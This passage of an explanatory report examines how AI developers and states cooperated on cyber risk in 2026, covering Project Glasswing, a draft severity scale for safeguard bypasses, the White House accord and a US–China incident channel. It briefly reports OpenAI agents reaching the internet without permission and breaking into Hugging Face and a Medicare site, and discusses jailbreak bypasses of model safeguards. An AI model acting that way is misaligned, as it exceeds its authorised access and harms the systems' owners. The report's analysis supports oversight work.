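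Open release also gives attackers the same model on the same day. As in the earlier race, defenders then benefit overall only if open models also speed up repairs or catch flaws before software ships. Nathan Lambert (2026), who writes about open models, returned to the issue on 30 October in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, after a wave of critical flaws that some people called "Black October". He thinks the cyber risks of AI began to materialise that month, but that much of the strain on security teams came from a faster effort to fix flaws.

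## On what have rival developers and rival states cooperated?

A developer that holds back a model alone can lose customers to one that does not, while giving defenders only a short head start. Rivals can avoid part of this problem by acting together, but in 2026 they did so mainly where they had to give up little. Competitors used the same model to repair software that others depend on, and six companies signed a voluntary accord on oversight. The United States and China agreed to warn each other about AI incidents. None of these arrangements requires anyone to hold back a model.

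### Repairing software together

Google and Microsoft sell their own AI models, but both joined Project Glasswing and ran Anthropic's model on their code. Joining required little trust, because each member mostly repaired its own products and so gained even if the others did nothing. Cloudflare, for example, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic. Members also shared some of their methods. Cisco published the specification for its system of evaluating findings so that other defenders could build similar ones. Anthropic could withdraw access from a member that broke its terms, but no outside body checked whether members repaired what they found.

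Nobody owns open-source software in the same way, so companies have to share the cost of repairing it or rely on volunteers. Suppose a repair programme costs $10 million and saves each of five companies $4 million. No company would pay for it alone. If all five share the cost, each pays $2 million and comes out $2 million ahead, but each would do better if the other four paid. A company that stood to save more than $10 million would fund the programme alone, which may be why very large users of open-source code are often the ones that pay.

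Alpha-Omega, a project of the Open Source Security Foundation, works on this problem. Microsoft and Google provided its initial funding in 2022, though donors can stop paying if they lose interest. In May 2026, Anthropic announced a partnership with Alpha-Omega to help maintainers sort and process bug reports. This help has not yet ended the shortage of maintainers' time, since the number of Anthropic-reported flaws not known to have been fixed tripled between May and November.

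### Sharing information about threats and safeguards

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI belong to an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, and each has published a framework for managing dangerous capabilities. Members use the Forum to exchange threat reports. If one developer describes how a criminal disguised his requests, the others can look for the same trick when he moves to their models. The developer that shares the report loses almost nothing, because few customers choose a model for its maker's skill at spotting criminals. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much the members share, because the reports are normally confidential.

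The dispute over Fable 5 in June showed that developers and officials had no common way to describe how serious a safeguard failure was. CyberScoop quotes Christopher Padilla, a former US export-control official, as saying that the administration's record on AI illustrated "the risks of ad hoc, transactional policymaking".

After Fable's return in July, Anthropic published the severity scale it had been working on with its Glasswing partners, but only as an early draft open to comments. No agreed final version seems to have followed. The scale has five levels, from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A bypass earns points for four things:

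- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily attackers could discover it

Reviewers may raise the level set by the total, for instance if the bypass has already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, but they may not lower it. A bypass that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets level 0, with no further scoring. In Anthropic's example, a bypass that led a model to the Log4j flaw in December 2021, when no other tool could find it, would have been rated more severe. The same bypass would be rated 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

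This rule is sensible, but it also favours Anthropic's side of the June dispute. If, as Anthropic says, weaker models could match what Amazon got from Fable, Amazon's bypass would probably have rated 0. Reviewers who stop there could dismiss a bypass that also works on harder tasks, so they would need to try it on tasks that only the strongest models can do before giving it a 0.

Someone also has to rate each bypass on the scale. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many developers before release. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, he writes that developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how severe the problems are, set their own timetables for fixing them and do not guarantee that they will act. Anthropic's draft names nobody to settle such disagreements, so a developer that underrates a bypass risks little more than criticism.

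### Promising outside oversight

Developers would have to give up much more to accept a shared limit on what they build or release. The "Pacing the Frontier" letter of July 2026 publicly raised the idea of a slower pace, but the leading companies offered mostly oversight. In September Anthropic pledged to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same.

An embedded evaluator could watch training and hear about internal warnings, such as the one in May when an OpenAI team saw agents reach the internet without permission. An evaluator who only briefly tests a nearly finished model would miss both. The value of the pledges depends on whether evaluators may publish without the company's approval, and either company can withdraw its pledge. METR's reliance on Anthropic's own account of Mythos 5.2 suggests that outside reviewers were not yet fully independent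 in November.

On 29 September Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign. Each signatory promised to set up internal controls against dangers including its models hacking into systems, and a team to check that those controls work. Each also promised to bring in an external auditor and put an independent committee of its board in charge of these measures.

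The signatories took nine weeks to agree on dates, and what they had agreed by early December was mostly when to start. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines set on 3 December. By 31 December, companies are to form the internal team, hire the auditor and announce how they will put the controls in place. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then.

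President Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it provides no common auditor or testing method, so each company can choose its own. Auditors assess whether a company's controls work as intended, so a company with weak controls could pass. In July, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had judged that developers' existing safety frameworks had "weak teeth", partly because some lacked numerical thresholds and clear authority to make decisions. The accord adds audits but does not fill those two gaps. Developers also made voluntary promises to the White House in 2023 and kept them to very different degrees.

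A company that ignores the accord does face a political risk, because the text says its steps might later become law. A federal task force will also report on AI's risks and opportunities. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the task force has 120 days from its announcement on 4 October, which means until about 1 February. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter in mid-October.

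### Cooperation between states

Britain and the United States test models together. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that AISI and CAISI published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 on 23 July, a week after its release and four days before its maker was due to publish the weights. This let defenders read about its abilities before they faced copies that nobody could withdraw. The overall score was a rough guide because it rested on ExploitBench alone. Each institute contributed staff and shared its results but gave up no capability, and each could check the other's work. But these are allies examining a third country's model, and their partnership did not stop Washington from cutting off British users of Fable in June.

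The United States and China have more reason to distrust each other. They held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements on next steps, which followed President Xi's visit to Washington that month. The White House said a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" would meet again "by November 2026", while Beijing said a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" would meet "in November 2026". Both statements promised a communication channel for incidents, but neither defined an incident.

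The two presidents also described their aims differently. According to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), Trump said before the summit that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. Xi said AI must always remain under human control.

In November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the US and China would also share methods for testing advanced models, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. But a week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that no public statement explained who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. The Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave 27 November as the date of the next dialogue. Whether the meeting took place is unconfirmed.

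Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said in an interview afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. The two governments would also have to decide which operations count as major, and a cyberattack might not. In the same interview, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. The United States had further restricted Chinese access to AI chips three days before the presidents met.

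A working channel needs an agreed threshold for sending an alert. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo suggests that an AI agent getting into the other country's systems without permission would be a likely trigger. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If OpenAI's break-in at the Australian Medicare site had happened in China, it would have met Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's.

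Triolo adds that both governments must first require their own companies to report serious incidents. Washington cannot pass on a warning it has not received, and under the main American reporting laws so far, reports go to state rather than federal officials.

### Why cyber agreements are hard to verify

Cyber-capable models are harder to count than missiles because a model is a file that its owner can copy in secret. Even an inspector who obtained the file could not tell from it how the owner uses the model or what safeguards surround it. Large training runs are easier to detect because they need many chips and a lot of electricity, but detecting one doesn't reveal how a state later uses the model.

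Victims also struggle to identify their attackers. Even OpenAI, which had records of its agents' actions, took days to realise that the agents had broken into Hugging Face. A foreign government without such records would usually need longer, and a skilled attacker would try to mislead it.

States also want to keep their tools. The NSA would have to open its stock to inspectors to prove that it held no exploits for Chinese routers, and an exploit loses most of its value once the other side has seen it. Each state in an agreement to give up such tools would therefore have to trust a promise that it could not check unless the other exposed its secrets.

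Slow detection weakens agreements because it lets a cheat profit for longer. In the earlier game between two developers, each earned 6 if both held back and 3 if both released, while a developer that released alone earned 8. Suppose they play every month, and each month's profit counts for δ times as much as the previous month's. If one secretly breaks the agreement, its rival finds out after L months and stops holding back for good. Keeping the agreement then pays as long as

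δ^L ≥ 0.4.

When δ is 0.9, the agreement survives if a breach would stay hidden for no more than eight months. If rapid progress makes later profits count for less and δ falls to 0.8, that maximum drops to four months. A public release is visible at once, so rivals can enforce a limit on releases fairly easily. Secret training or attacks could stay hidden for much longer.

The US–China channel avoids some of these difficulties because it involves warnings rather than disarmament. But a warning only works if the government that receives it believes it. Suppose AI agents from one country break into the other's systems 100 times, 10 by accident and 90 on purpose. If the first country reports every accident and also passes off 18 of the deliberate attacks as accidents, only 10 of its 28 warnings (36%) are true.

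A warning is more believable if it comes before the victim has noticed the operation, because a spy has little reason to reveal an operation that is still undetected. If five of the accidents and one of the deliberate attacks led to such a warning, five of the six early warnings (83%) would be true. Here too, a government depends on how quickly its developers notice what their agents have done.

### Shared losses or low costs?

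One possible explanation of this record is that rivals cooperate when they run the same software and would suffer from the same flaws. Another is that they cooperate when they can do so without losing market share or, for states, power.

| Arrangement | Do the parties depend on the same software? | Cost to each party's position | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing | Largely | Low | Members found and repaired flaws |
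| Alpha-Omega | Yes | Very low | Partnership announced |
| Severity scale | Not directly relevant | Low | Draft published |
| White House accord | Not directly relevant | Low | First deadlines set |
| US–China channel | Largely | Low | Announced, with no published threshold |
| Joint limit on training or release | Largely | High | No public agreement |

Every arrangement in the table, including the missing one, is consistent with the idea that rivals cooperate when it demands little of them. The year's most demanding restraint, the pauses in training at OpenAI and Anthropic, was not cooperation, since each company acted on its own. But this idea does not explain why some undemanding arrangements achieved so much more than others. The severity scale, for example, would demand very little of those drafting it, yet it still seems to be a draft.

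Shared software helps to explain why Glasswing produced repairs while the accord has so far only set dates. It cannot be the whole explanation, because American and Chinese organisations both depend on Linux, yet their countries share no comparable repair programme. Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled companies and China's limits on sharing flaws abroad are both obstacles. Each state would suffer from the flaws in Linux but might also want to use them against the other.

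Rivals therefore seem to cooperate only when doing so demands little of them. They seem to act on easy promises when they face a shared loss, unless they also hope to exploit the same weakness. This reading is tentative because there are so few cases. Glasswing may have progressed just as much because it began almost six months before the accord and its members could benefit without waiting for anyone else.

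### When does cooperation become collusion?

Competition law also discourages the costlier kinds of cooperation. In the game, each developer earns twice as much when both hold back as when both release, and part of that extra profit may come from customers who pay more or wait longer. A court could therefore see an agreement to delay releases as an ordinary cartel. Good intentions may not be a defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding, rejecting its argument that price competition would lead to unsafe work.

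Sharing technical warnings is much safer legally. The US competition authorities said in 2014 that properly designed exchanges of cyber threat information were unlikely to break the law. Developers can also promise restraint separately, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their evaluators, or ask the government to impose the same limit on everyone. A public rule also covers companies that would not join a voluntary agreement.

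Critics also suspect that large developers use safety to keep smaller ones out of the market. A $5 million audit would take 0.05% of revenue at a company that earns $10 billion, but 10% at one that earns $50 million. Standards can also favour one way of doing business. Anthropic's severity scale assumes that a developer runs the model and controls its safeguards, which suits closed models better than open-weight ones.

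The accord excludes nobody, because it places no duty on companies that have not signed. Training a leading model also costs far more than an audit, so the audit would rarely stop a newcomer from competing at that level. The charge of exclusion would be stronger if the accord became law. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so six large companies could write rules for competitors who had no part in drafting them. Lawmakers could limit that danger by applying the rules only to the most capable models and by giving smaller developers, open-source maintainers and independent testers a say in the standards.
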